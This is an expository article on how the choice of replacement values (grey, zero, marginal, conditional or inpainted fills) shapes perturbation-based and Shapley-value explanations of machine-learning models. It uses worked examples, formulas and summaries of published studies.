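# Counterfactual explanations and in-filling: how the choice of replacement values shapes what an explanation says about a model

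## Why explaining a prediction requires replacement values

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by comparing it with the model's output for a different input. Most often, someone hides part of the input, such as a patch of a photograph or one entry in a patient's record, and measures how much the prediction changes. Nearly all models accept only complete inputs, so other values have to replace the hidden part. These values are called the fill, and inserting them is called in-filling. Changing the fill can reverse an explanation even when the model, the input and the hidden region stay the same.

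### One photograph, several fills

A photograph of a railway freight car shows how large the effect can be. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) gave it to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network assigned the class "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a small grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out the background but leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen then replaced the same regions with content from an inpainter, a generative network that fills in missing parts of images.

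| Hidden part | Fill | Probability of "freight car" | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0.832 | |
| part of the car | grey | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| part of the car | inpainted | 0.840 | −0.008 |
| background | grey | 0.003 | 0.829 |
| background | inpainted | 0.898 | −0.066 |
| the whole car | inpainted | 0.001 | 0.831 |

The classifier's output was 0.832 on the real photograph and 0.391 with the grey square covering part of the car. The square removed part of the car from view, but it also added a flat grey shape with four sharp edges, and either change could have lowered the output. We therefore can't conclude from the drop alone that the covered part supplied about half the evidence.

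The 0.003 is harder to believe, because most of the drop must have come from the grey. The inpainted background also removed the original surroundings, yet the probability rose to 0.898. This is evidence against taking the 0.003 at face value, which would mean that the classifier recognises freight cars by their surroundings and gets almost nothing from the car. Some classifiers do rely on surroundings in this way. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow, so a classifier could score perfectly on polar bears by detecting snow.

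The inpainted scores should also be treated with some caution, because each depends on the inpainter as well as the classifier. The picture that scored 0.840 still showed a whole freight car, because the inpainter had completed the missing piece. The classifier evidently did not need the original pixels once something car-like replaced them, but it may still use that part of the car. In the picture that scored 0.898, the inpainter had the car to work from, so it would tend to paint surroundings that suit a freight car. If the classifier relied on railway track, the inpainter may have put track back. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of how replacement values affect tests of explanations, concludes that with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, it is difficult to tell the inpainter's influence from that of the model under study.

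The classifier and inpainter in this example are old, but the problem remains. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) still starts by objecting that replacing pixels with a set colour makes unrealistic images whose visible artefacts can mislead the model.

### Scores, masks and attributions

A *feature* is whatever part of the input an explanation treats as a unit: a pixel, a group of similar neighbouring pixels, a word, a patient's age. The *model score* is the output being explained, usually the probability of one class. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the freight car's probabilities of 0.832, 0.391 and 0.003 become log-odds of 1.60, −0.44 and −5.81. The gap between 0.391 and 0.003 is slightly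 smaller than the gap between 0.832 and 0.391 in probability, but more than twice as large in log-odds. The choice of score therefore affects which hidden region looks important.

A *mask*, z, records which features stay (1) and which go (0). If x is the original input and x̂ the fill, the model receives

$$\tilde{x} = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat{x}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Take a row of four pixels with brightness (200, 180, 90, 60), the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) and a fill of 124 everywhere. The model gets (200, 180, 124, 124). Some methods also allow mask values between 0 and 1, which blend the original with the fill. Papers disagree about which way round the mask goes: Chang and colleagues use 1 for "kept", as here, while Agarwal and Nguyen use 1 for "removed".

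An *attribution* measures how much a feature contributed to the prediction. For images, the attributions together form a saliency map. The simplest method replaces a feature with a fill value and subtracts the classifier's new score from its original score. In Agarwal and Nguyen's version, a grey square 29 pixels wide slides across a 224-pixel-wide image in steps of three pixels, so the classifier runs once for each of 4,356 positions (66 by 66). Because each value in the map compares a real photograph with a filled one, any effect of the fill itself on the score is counted as the contribution of the hidden pixels.

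The fill can strongly affect the prediction because a filled input is often *off-distribution*, which *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) defines as statistically different from natural examples in the dataset. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right on images like those in the dataset. It does little to constrain the output for an image of a freight car half covered in grey, but the network still returns a probability. *Back to the Baseline* compared eleven fills on a ResNet50V2 and found some much further off-distribution than others. The network assigned a high probability to a class for some fills even when they replaced the entire photograph.

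The map can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive attribution* credits a feature that does not affect the model's output, and a *false negative* fails to credit one that does. Both are judged by the model's behaviour, not by what a person thinks should matter. If a classifier detects polar bears by the snow, a map that highlights the snow is correct and one that highlights the bear is a false positive. In the freight-car example, most of the 0.829 that the grey fill credits to the background is very probably a false positive. The −0.008 for the inpainted piece of car might be a false negative, but the table does not give enough information to tell.

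The freight car example reflects a wider pattern. Agarwal and Nguyen used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs to measure how much the probability changed when a 53-pixel square outside the box around the object was replaced. The average change was 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainted content. Some of the 0.09 may reflect real reliance on context, and an inpainter may restore some of that context, so neither figure measures error alone. Still, with the squares in the same positions, grey changed the probability more than twice as much as inpainting did.

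### Why a network cannot take a gap

Most models can't accept the photograph with a hole in it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) survey 26 explanation methods in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* and point out that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so a feature can't be removed simply by withholding it.

Skipping a missing pixel in a convolutional network is the same as filling it with zero. Such a network slides small filters across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies every pixel in its window by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For a window of three pixels, the result is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. If the middle pixel is missing and the programmer skips its term, the result is w₁x₁ + w₃x₃ + b, exactly what the filter would give for x₂ = 0. Zero represents a colour, which in Agarwal and Nguyen's set-up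 is the grey of the sliding square, the average colour of ImageNet.

Zero is not necessarily a neutral replacement value. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trace the popularity of black pixels to the assumption that inputs near zero mean little to a simple model. They call the choice arbitrary when only part of the image is hidden or the model has additive constants like b. When they masked regions of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 classified the results as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable answer for a picture scattered with black squares, but it has nothing to do with the flatworm.

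Vision transformers are a partial exception to the need for replacement values. They turn each patch of an image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Their attention layers, which combine information across tokens, can process any number of tokens, so an investigator can remove a region's tokens without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this to the flatworm image, the transformer kept its original prediction or switched to "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast: transformers still classified images correctly after losing tokens, while a ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions.

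That option requires a transformer and enough access to change how it runs. The architecture also doesn't help if somebody blacks out pixels in the usual way. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they set irrelevant regions to zero, its output changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

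Although Jain and colleagues say that removal is easier in text because words can be deleted, Sridhar and colleagues list text among the inputs from which true removal is often infeasible. Their caution seems right, because deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a complete sentence with a different meaning.

### Two things called counterfactual explanation

Removal implies replacement outside machine learning as well. A driver takes an unfamiliar road home and crashes. If we think he would have been safe had he not taken it, we are assuming he would have taken another road, and we may be wrong if that road was icy. Psychologists call this reasoning a subtractive counterfactual. Covert and colleagues observe in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the longer version of their survey, that explanations by feature removal have the same structure.

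The phrase "counterfactual explanation" can also refer to finding a nearby input that produces a different outcome. For example, a model rejects a loan application, and the applicant learns that it would have approved the same application with a somewhat higher income. *Explaining by Removing* credits an influential proposal of this kind to Wachter and colleagues in 2017. The complete alternative input is a *whole-input counterfactual*, and the methods that search for one have their own difficulties.

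When someone replaces part of an input to see whether it mattered, the replacement values are only a tool for the test, and ideally they contribute nothing themselves. In a whole-input counterfactual, by contrast, the new values are the explanation, and the applicant is meant to read them. *Explaining by Removing* describes a trade-off here between simplicity and completeness. A single altered application is easy to understand, but it would take many to show how the model depends on every feature. Attributions summarize many removals at once, but people find them harder to interpret.

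The literature doesn't use the terms "counterfactual" and "in-filling" consistently. Chang and colleagues call their in-filled images counterfactual, although they replace only a region of each image. A hybrid of the two, the "evidence counterfactual", is the smallest region whose removal changes the label.

### Deletion and preservation

Explaining a prediction by replacing part of the input also requires choosing what to look for. The *deletion question* is which smallest part, when replaced, most lowers the model's score for a class. The *preservation question* is which smallest part keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. Dabkowski and Gal call the answers the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. Shortly before, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) had set up the same pair as a deletion game and a preservation game in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes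 by Meaningful Perturbation*. Later methods search for such regions automatically.

The answers can differ a lot for one image. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of several seals in which part of one face, with the whiskers, was sufficient for the classifier to be over 90 per cent confident of "seal", although a person would struggle to recognise the fragment. The destroying region was much larger because the evidence for seals was redundant, and nearly all of it had to be removed before the score fell sharply.

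The freight-car table contains a rough version of each test. Inpainting the car away left a probability of 0.001, so the car was necessary. Keeping the car and replacing the background tests whether the car was sufficient. It was sufficient when the background was inpainted, but not when it was filled with grey. The results of preservation tests generally depend on the fill in this way, because when the kept region is small, the fill makes up most of the picture.

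### The families of fill

No option is free of side effects. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a region painted green, which a classifier may treat as grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Fong and Vedaldi make the general point that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the changes made to the input. The replacements in use fall into a few families, illustrated here with a missing age in a patient's record:

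- **Fixed fill:** the same rule whatever the data look like, such as zero, black, grey or blur (an age of 0).
- **Marginal fill:** values drawn from the data without regard to the part that is kept (the age of a random patient).
- **Conditional fill:** values that occur in the data together with the part that is kept (the age of a patient whose other entries match).
- **Generative fill:** the output of a trained generative model, usually as an approximation of the conditional fill (an age generated from the other entries).

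A few methods try to avoid using a neutral fill. Besides dropping tokens, Covert and colleagues list training a model with features missing, so that it learns to treat a placeholder as "absent", and training a separate model for every subset of features. Both require a lot of computation, and they can end up explaining a different model from the one that made the prediction. For example, an explanation of a network retrained to handle black squares may not hold for the original network.

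## Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

Suppose a clinic's model predicts a health risk from age, height and weight, and someone wants to know how much a four-year-old girl's height and weight contributed to her prediction. A fixed fill might replace them with the clinic's averages, a marginal fill with values from patients of all ages, and a conditional fill with values from other four-year-olds. The choice of fill therefore determines which question the explanation answers, and researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which question that should be.

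### The output with features removed

Let S be the set of features that an explanation keeps (those with a 1 in the mask) and S̄ the set that it removes. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S are available. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give three main ways to define it:

$$\text{Fixed:}\quad v(S) = f(x_S,\; b_{\bar S})$$

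$$\text{Marginal:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\,\sim\, p(X_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$\text{Conditional:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\,\sim\, p(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S = x_S)}\big[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The *baseline* b is a single complete set of replacement values, and 𝔼 is the average over values drawn from the distribution in the subscript. The conditional formula differs from the marginal one only by adding the condition X_S = x_S, which restricts the draws to values that occur together with x_S, the part of the input that is kept.

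The marginal average is easy to estimate by copying the kept values into every row of a dataset, running the model on each result, and taking the mean. A marginal fill is therefore the average of fixed fills, with each row serving once as the baseline. The conditional average should use only the rows that match the kept values, and there may be almost none. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, whose exact height hardly anyone else in the data will share. In practice, conditional fills rely on approximations, which introduce their own errors.

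Two variants draw the removed features independently of each other. The *product-of-marginals* fill draws each from its own distribution in the data, so the girl might get one patient's height of 180 cm and another patient's weight of 12 kg. An ordinary marginal fill takes both from the same patient. The *uniform* fill draws each feature from its range with every value equally likely, however rare it is in the data.

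Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a small example in which drawing features separately changes the model's average output. The model multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are both 1 half the time. With both features removed, a marginal fill gives an average output of 0.5, because half the rows are (1, 1). Drawing the features separately produces (1, 1) a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 0.25.

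If all the features are independent, the marginal, product-of-marginals and conditional fills are the same, so the dispute is about features that depend on each other. If height didn't depend on age, for example, other patients' heights would be as suitable for a four-year-old as for anyone else.

### Which methods use which fill

Covert and colleagues describe every method in their survey by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarizes the measurements into an explanation. The choices are independent, so an investigator can change the fill without changing the rest of the method. The table groups some well-known methods by how they remove features.

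| Replacement | Methods |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Occlusion (hides one feature or patch at a time); RISE (averages the scores from many masks) |
| Other default values | LIME for images (fits a simple additive model to the scores of masked images) |
| Blur | Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations |
| Generative model | FIDO-CA, from Chang and colleagues |
| Uniform | IME, 2010 version |
| Product of marginals | QII |
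| Marginal | KernelSHAP; permutation tests (shuffle one column and measure the loss in accuracy) |
| Conditional | SHAP as first defined; SAGE and Shapley Effects (rate features over a whole dataset); PredDiff; conditional permutation tests |
| No fill: a separate model for each set of features | IME, 2009 version; feature ablation |
| No fill: training with features missing | INVASE |

IME, QII, SHAP and KernelSHAP all explain a single prediction and summarise it with the *Shapley value*, so they differ mainly in their fills. Game theorists devised the Shapley value to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, it measures each feature's contribution to the output as the change in v when that feature joins those already kept, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

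SHAP, the most widely used of these methods, can use either marginal or conditional fills. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined v(S) with a conditional average. Because that average was hard to compute, they suggested approximating it with the marginal one, which is exact when the features are independent. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose version, therefore uses marginal fills. TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, has both forms. Chen and colleagues classify "interventional" TreeSHAP as marginal and "path-dependent" TreeSHAP as an approximation to conditional. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP values" alone which fill a chart is based on, or which question about the model it addresses.

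### A two-feature example

The effect of the fill is easiest to see in a model whose workings are obvious. The model f = x₁ has two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and its output does not depend on x₂. Each feature is 1 half the time, and the two agree 90 per cent of the time, so (1, 1) and (0, 0) each have probability 0.45, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability 0.05. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

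With two features there are only two orders in which they can join, and the Shapley value of x₁ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

The formula for φ₂ is the same with the two features swapped. The output is 1 whenever x₁ stays, so v({1}) and v({1,2}) equal 1 under every fill, and the fills differ only when x₁ is missing.

| Fill | v(∅): both removed | v({2}): only x₂ kept | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
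|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the conditional row, x₁ is 1 with probability 0.9 when x₂ = 1, so keeping only x₂ gives an average output of 0.9. Then φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3 and φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2.

All four rows are correct. With a fill of 0, the attributions explain why the model returned 1 for this input and 0 for (0, 0), and x₁ accounts for the whole difference. With a fill of 1, the baseline is identical to the input, so there is no difference to explain. The marginal fill compares the output with its average of 0.5 and attributes the difference to x₁, the only feature the model uses. The conditional fill starts from the same average but measures how much knowing each feature changes the expected output. Knowing x₂ changes it greatly,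 even though the model never uses it.

The fixed rows depend on the baseline, and zero is as arbitrary a choice in tabular data as black is in an image. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, and explain its output for a man. If men are coded as 0, an all-zero baseline gives his gender an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1 in an equivalent model, the same baseline gives his gender an attribution of −10, even though the man and the prediction are the same. A baseline of averages removes this discrepancy in the linear model, but it compares the man with someone half male and half female.

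The attributions in the conditional row depend on how often x₁ and x₂ agree. If they agree at rate a, the attributions are 0.75 − a/2 for x₁ and a/2 − 0.25 for x₂. At a = 0.5 the features are independent and the attributions are (0.5, 0), the same as the marginal ones. As a rises, credit moves steadily from x₁ to x₂, even though the model stays the same. A conditional attribution therefore describes the model and the data together.

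### Two models that always give the same answer

Now suppose the features are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Then f = x₁ and a second model, g = x₂, return the same output for every input that occurs.

With conditional fills, each model has v(∅) = 0.5, and v = 1 once either feature is known, so both models get attributions of (0.25, 0.25). With marginal fills, f gets (0.5, 0) and g gets (0, 0.5), which identifies the feature each model uses.

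The marginal calculation runs the model on inputs that never occur. To find v({2}) for f, it keeps x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ from the full dataset, so half the time the input is (0, 1). The models differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so any method that distinguishes them must evaluate them on at least one of those inputs.

Conditional fills give two different formulas the same explanation here, so they fail if the explanation is meant to describe the formula inside the model. Marginal fills distinguish the formulas, but they are wrong for describing the model's behaviour on data that can occur, because both formulas behave the same way on that data.

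### The argument for marginal fills

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from the premise that an explanation is about a technical system whose inputs cause its output. They separate an object's true features from the numbers entered into the model. A child's true weight depends on age and height, but someone can enter any number in the weight field regardless of the other two. For example, the model will return an output for a four-year-old who weighs 80 kg.

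They then apply a principle from Judea Pearl's work on causality: to learn a cause's effect, one has to consider setting it, because merely observing it can mislead. If weight and height have a common cause, then patients with high weights also tend to be tall, and the predictions for heavy patients differ from the average partly because of height. Setting the weight field to a new value breaks this link and leaves the distribution of the other fields as it was. In Pearl's notation,

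$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where Y is the model's output and the right-hand side is the marginal average. The equation needs no theory of how height affects weight in people, because the only causal relation it uses is the one between the model's inputs and its output. On this view, the marginal average that Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation was the right quantity from the start.

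A further premise is that a feature the model doesn't use should get an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi call this the Dummy axiom and show how badly conditional fills can violate it. In one of their examples, the model returns y² and ignores a second feature, x. The input (x, y) = (5, 5) is very rare, and the rest of the data are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2). The average output is therefore about 2.5, which is about 22.5 less than the output for (5, 5). Because a 5 in either column occurs only in the rare input, conditional fills divide this difference equally between the two features, and x gets about 11.25. If y were the only feature, it would get the full 22.5, so including a feature that the model ignores halves y's attribution.

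They found the same thing with real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the trained model used only three of the ten features. Conditional fills, estimated from the training data, still gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor who requires a model to ignore some feature could see a large attribution for it and wrongly conclude that the model had used it.

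The violation is surprising because the Shapley value is popular largely for its axioms, one of which gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing. It can happen because the axiom applies to v, and with a conditional fill v can depend on a feature that f doesn't use. In the two-feature example, f doesn't depend on x₂, but adding x₂ to the coalition raises v from 0.5 to 0.9. The game-theoretic axioms still hold, but they don't guarantee what a user of the model would expect, which is zero attribution for a feature that f doesn't use.

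Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional fills and prefer a fixed baseline to a marginal fill. They prove that the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only attribution method that satisfies Dummy and four other axioms, apart from minor technical conditions. They suggest a randomly drawn baseline, which amounts to a marginal fill, when no single baseline is compelling.

One of those axioms, Symmetry, led to a smaller disagreement. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If the first feature is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, their marginal attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi count unequal attributions here as a failure, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its own average moves the output further from the average.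 Their reply is convincing if the question is why this output is unusual, which is the question a marginal fill addresses.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these support their case less than their argument does. They used linear models and took the true attribution of feature j to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, αⱼ(xⱼ − 𝔼[Xⱼ]). Marginal attributions came closer to this standard than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on 1,000 small models fitted to smartphone measurements of human activity. But for a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals this standard, so marginal fills could miss it only through sampling error. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional fills depart from the marginal answer, which does not show that the conditional answer is wrong.

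### The argument for conditional fills

The opposing case, for conditional replacement, takes v(S) to be the output we should expect from f when we know only the features in S. Suppose we know only that x₂ = 1, and that x₁ agrees with x₂ 90 per cent of the time in the data. We should then expect an output of 0.9. A marginal fill gives 0.5 because it draws x₁ without regard to the value of x₂.

*Explaining by Removing* puts this in general terms, arguing that the conditional distribution is the only way to average over missing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. For a model that predicts the probability of an outcome y, the relevant rule is

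$$p(y \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x_S,\; X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

If the model's full predictions are correct, the conditional average gives the correct prediction from the kept features alone. Attributions built on conditional fills therefore measure how much information each feature supplies. The marginal average generally doesn't give the correct prediction when the features are dependent.

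Janzing and colleagues accept the probability but reject the premise that v(S) should be a prediction from partial information. They want v(S) to be the result of setting some of the inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland accept the premise, and they developed more accurate estimates of conditional averages for dependent features. If the goal is to estimate v(S) as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it, KernelSHAP's assumption of independence introduces error, which the method of Aas and colleagues corrects. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage such corrections, which they think make a sound method worse.

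Another argument for conditional fills is that when features are correlated, marginal replacement creates unrealistic combinations, such as a four-year-old who weighs 80 kg, and forces the model to extrapolate. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, attributes this argument to Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021). A marginal attribution may average over many such off-distribution inputs. A developer can also deliberately build a model to behave differently on unrealistic probes than on real data.

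This is a serious objection to marginal fills when the aim is to describe the model in use. It has less force when the aim is to find out which inputs the model reads, because f and g in the example above differ only on impossible inputs, and an investigator cannot tell them apart without using such inputs. When features are only partly correlated, some realistic inputs also distinguish the two models, such as the 10 per cent of cases in which x₁ and x₂ disagree, but these become rarer as the correlation rises.

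Advocates of conditional fills also argue that spreading credit to unused features can reveal hidden dependencies, a point for which Chen and colleagues cite Frye and colleagues (2020). Suppose that x₂ records membership of a protected group and x₁ is a postcode. If a lender's model uses only the postcode, x₂ has a marginal attribution of 0, even though the model's decisions follow group membership 90 per cent of the time. The conditional attribution of 0.2 is a sign of that dependence.

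Sundararajan and Najmi's fairness audit depends on the same property, which they consider a defect. Their auditor wants to know whether the lender's model takes the protected feature as an input, and for that purpose 0.2 is a false alarm. The 0 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the decisions carry information about the protected group. Neither number establishes whether the lender has discriminated. Even the conditional attribution can't distinguish a model that uses the protected feature directly from one that uses a perfect stand-in, since both would get (0.25, 0.25).

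Chen and colleagues describe a similar medical case from an earlier study by Chen and others. A model predicted mortality without using body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference and systolic blood pressure. A programmer looking for the model's inputs would call that a false positive, while an epidemiologist might find it informative.

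Such disagreements are hard to resolve with more evidence about models, because the two sides want different things from an explanation. Oh credits another paper by Chen and colleagues (2020) with the view that an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data, and that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose.

### How much the choice changes in practice

Oh's August 2026 paper introduces a method that labels how each feature acts in a prediction, for instance whether other features amplify its effect or make it redundant. The method uses marginal fills by default, but Oh recommends reporting results for both marginal and conditional fills when features are strongly correlated.

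Oh tested how much the choice mattered on random forests trained on six tabular datasets, explaining 20 inputs from each dataset with both kinds of fill. For the conditional fill, he drew replacements from the training rows nearest to the input, measuring distance on the two features most correlated with the feature under study. He then compared the feature rankings from the two fills using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

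On medical insurance data, τ was between 0.80 and 0.82. On California house prices it was between 0.47 and 0.58, so roughly a quarter of feature pairs swapped order. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, moved the most. The two versions shared between 50 and 93 per cent of their top three features, depending on the dataset and the size of the neighbourhood. Someone who reports only the top three could therefore name quite different features after changing only the fill.

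These figures don't measure the distance between a marginal fill and a true conditional one, because the neighbours only approximate the conditional distribution. In five of the six datasets, the rankings became more alike each time Oh enlarged the neighbourhood, from 20 rows to 50 and then to 200. We should expect this, since drawing values from a neighbourhood that included the whole dataset would be a marginal fill.

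In another test, Oh compared the fills on a simulated problem with correlated features, where he knew which pair of features interacted. Marginal fills identified the pair more accurately. However, the test measured how well the fills reflected the formula that generated the data, and marginal fills are better suited to that task. A test of how much information each feature carries might well have favoured conditional fills.

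### Choosing a fill for a purpose

Marginal replacement is usually the right choice for debugging a model, because it shows how the output changes when one input changes and the others don't. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal Shapley values for this purpose because they can show whether a model depends on body mass index or on weight, even though the two are closely correlated. Oh tested an extreme case in which one feature was nearly a copy of another. The trained models relied mainly on one of the two, and for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, his marginal procedure labelled the copy inactive in 72 per cent of cases. A programmer deciding which column to repair or delete needs to know which one the model uses. If an attribution looks surprising, the programmer should also check whether it comes from replacement rows that could never occur.

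Someone who uses a model to study the data has more reason to choose conditional fills. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about mortality doesn't care which of two equivalent columns the model learned to use, and conditional fills assign importance to both. They don't show that either measurement causes death, and if the model has learned the data poorly, explanations of it will describe the data poorly with any fill.

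People affected by a decision usually want to compare it with a particular alternative, and a fixed fill can supply that alternative. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a loan applicant whom a model has rejected. If the baseline has the applicant's age, age gets no attribution, and the explanation concentrates on things the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. The comparison can also be with a group. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing baselines from older men to explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from his peers'.

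Conditional attributions are risky as advice. If f in the two-feature example decided on loans, an applicant refused at (0, 0) would get attributions of −0.3 and −0.2, and might try to change x₂, which would achieve nothing because the model ignores it. Marginal attributions avoid this mistake, but they describe changing one entry in the application while the others stay fixed. In practice, a new job may raise the applicant's income and shorten their time with their current employer, and the model may respond to both. Some versions of the Shapley value account for such connections, but they require a causal diagram, which Chen and colleagues say is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

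## Measures for comparing fills

Researchers who have chosen between fixed, marginal and conditional replacement still have many possible fills to compare. Some measures score the filled input, and others score the resulting explanation map. Nearly all of these measures can give a good score to a bad fill or map, so a score means little unless the reader knows which failures the measure misses.

### Two competing demands

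A filled input should look like real data to the model and should no longer contain the masked information. These requirements conflict, because restoring the original pixels gives a perfectly realistic image but removes no information. Random noise removes much of the information, but the result doesn't look like a photograph.

*Back to the Baseline* puts a number on each demand. For removal, it tracks how far the model's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) fall as the fill spreads over the image. For realism, it takes the distance from the filled image to the nearest ordinary image,

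$$d(\tilde{x}) = \min_i \lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

where h(x) is the list of features that the network computes from x just before its final scores. None of the fills tested there did well on both. The distance describes the model's view of the image, so a picture that people find bizarre can count as realistic if its features are ordinary. That is defensible, since the model's behaviour is what needs explaining.

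### Class probability after filling

Chang and colleagues masked random pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, filled them in, and measured the classifier's probability for the true class. Random pixels rarely include all the evidence for that class, so the probability should stay high, and a sharp drop is probably due to the fill. This inference weakens as the share of masked pixels grows, because the mask eventually removes the evidence itself.

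Agarwal and Nguyen ran the opposite test. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the whole outlined area, and counted how many pictures a second classifier still recognised. The classifier had recognised 92.3 per cent of the untouched photographs. A high score on this test is bad, because removing the bird should also remove the evidence for it.

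The two tests are most useful together, since each has a trivial winner:

| Fill | True-class score, random pixels filled | True-class score, object filled |
|---|---|---|
| Original values put back | high (good) | high (bad) |
| Random noise | low (bad) | low (good) |
| Ideal fill | high | low |

The object test assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If it detects polar bears by the snow around them, it will still predict "polar bear" after a perfect removal, and the fill will wrongly score poorly.

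The outline can also give the object away. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the class is simply whether an object is on the left or the right. If the mask covers the object, the position of the hole reveals the answer. They separate this leak from the evidence in the remaining pixels:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

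C is the class, M the mask, x′ the filled image, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term on the right is the evidence in the pixels, the second is what the mask's shape reveals about the class by itself, and the third offsets the second. If the fill is a colour reserved for that purpose, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full. Rong and colleagues therefore want fills that make I(x′;M) as small as possible, so that filled pixels are hard to tell from original ones. Their analysis concerns classifiers retrained on filled images, which can learn to associate mask shapes with classes.

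### Shift in predicted classes

Missingness bias shows up across a whole dataset as a drift towards certain answers. Sridhar and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. If q_k is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class k, and r_k the share after random masking, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_k r_k \ln \frac{r_k}{q_k}$$

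Suppose a model calls half of a set of brain scans healthy and half tumours, and after masking the split is 80/20. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the distributions swapped it would be 0.22, so the order matters when comparing papers.

Jain and colleagues report entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its answers evenly over the classes. In the example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50. This fall of 0.19 matches the other measure, as it always does when the clean predictions are evenly spread.

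Both measures use only the top class, so they miss a drop in a tumour's probability from 0.99 to 0.51. Opposite changes also cancel out. If masking changes the prediction from healthy to tumour for 20 scans in every 100, and from tumour to healthy for another 20, the divergence is zero although 40 per cent of the predictions have changed. Jain and colleagues detect these cancelled changes by counting the share of predictions that flip. They also grade the flips using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, so that "flatworm" to "sea slug" counts as a smaller error than "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle". A flip is not always an error, because removing the relevant part of an image ought to change the prediction, so they also repeat the count with the least relevant regions removed first.

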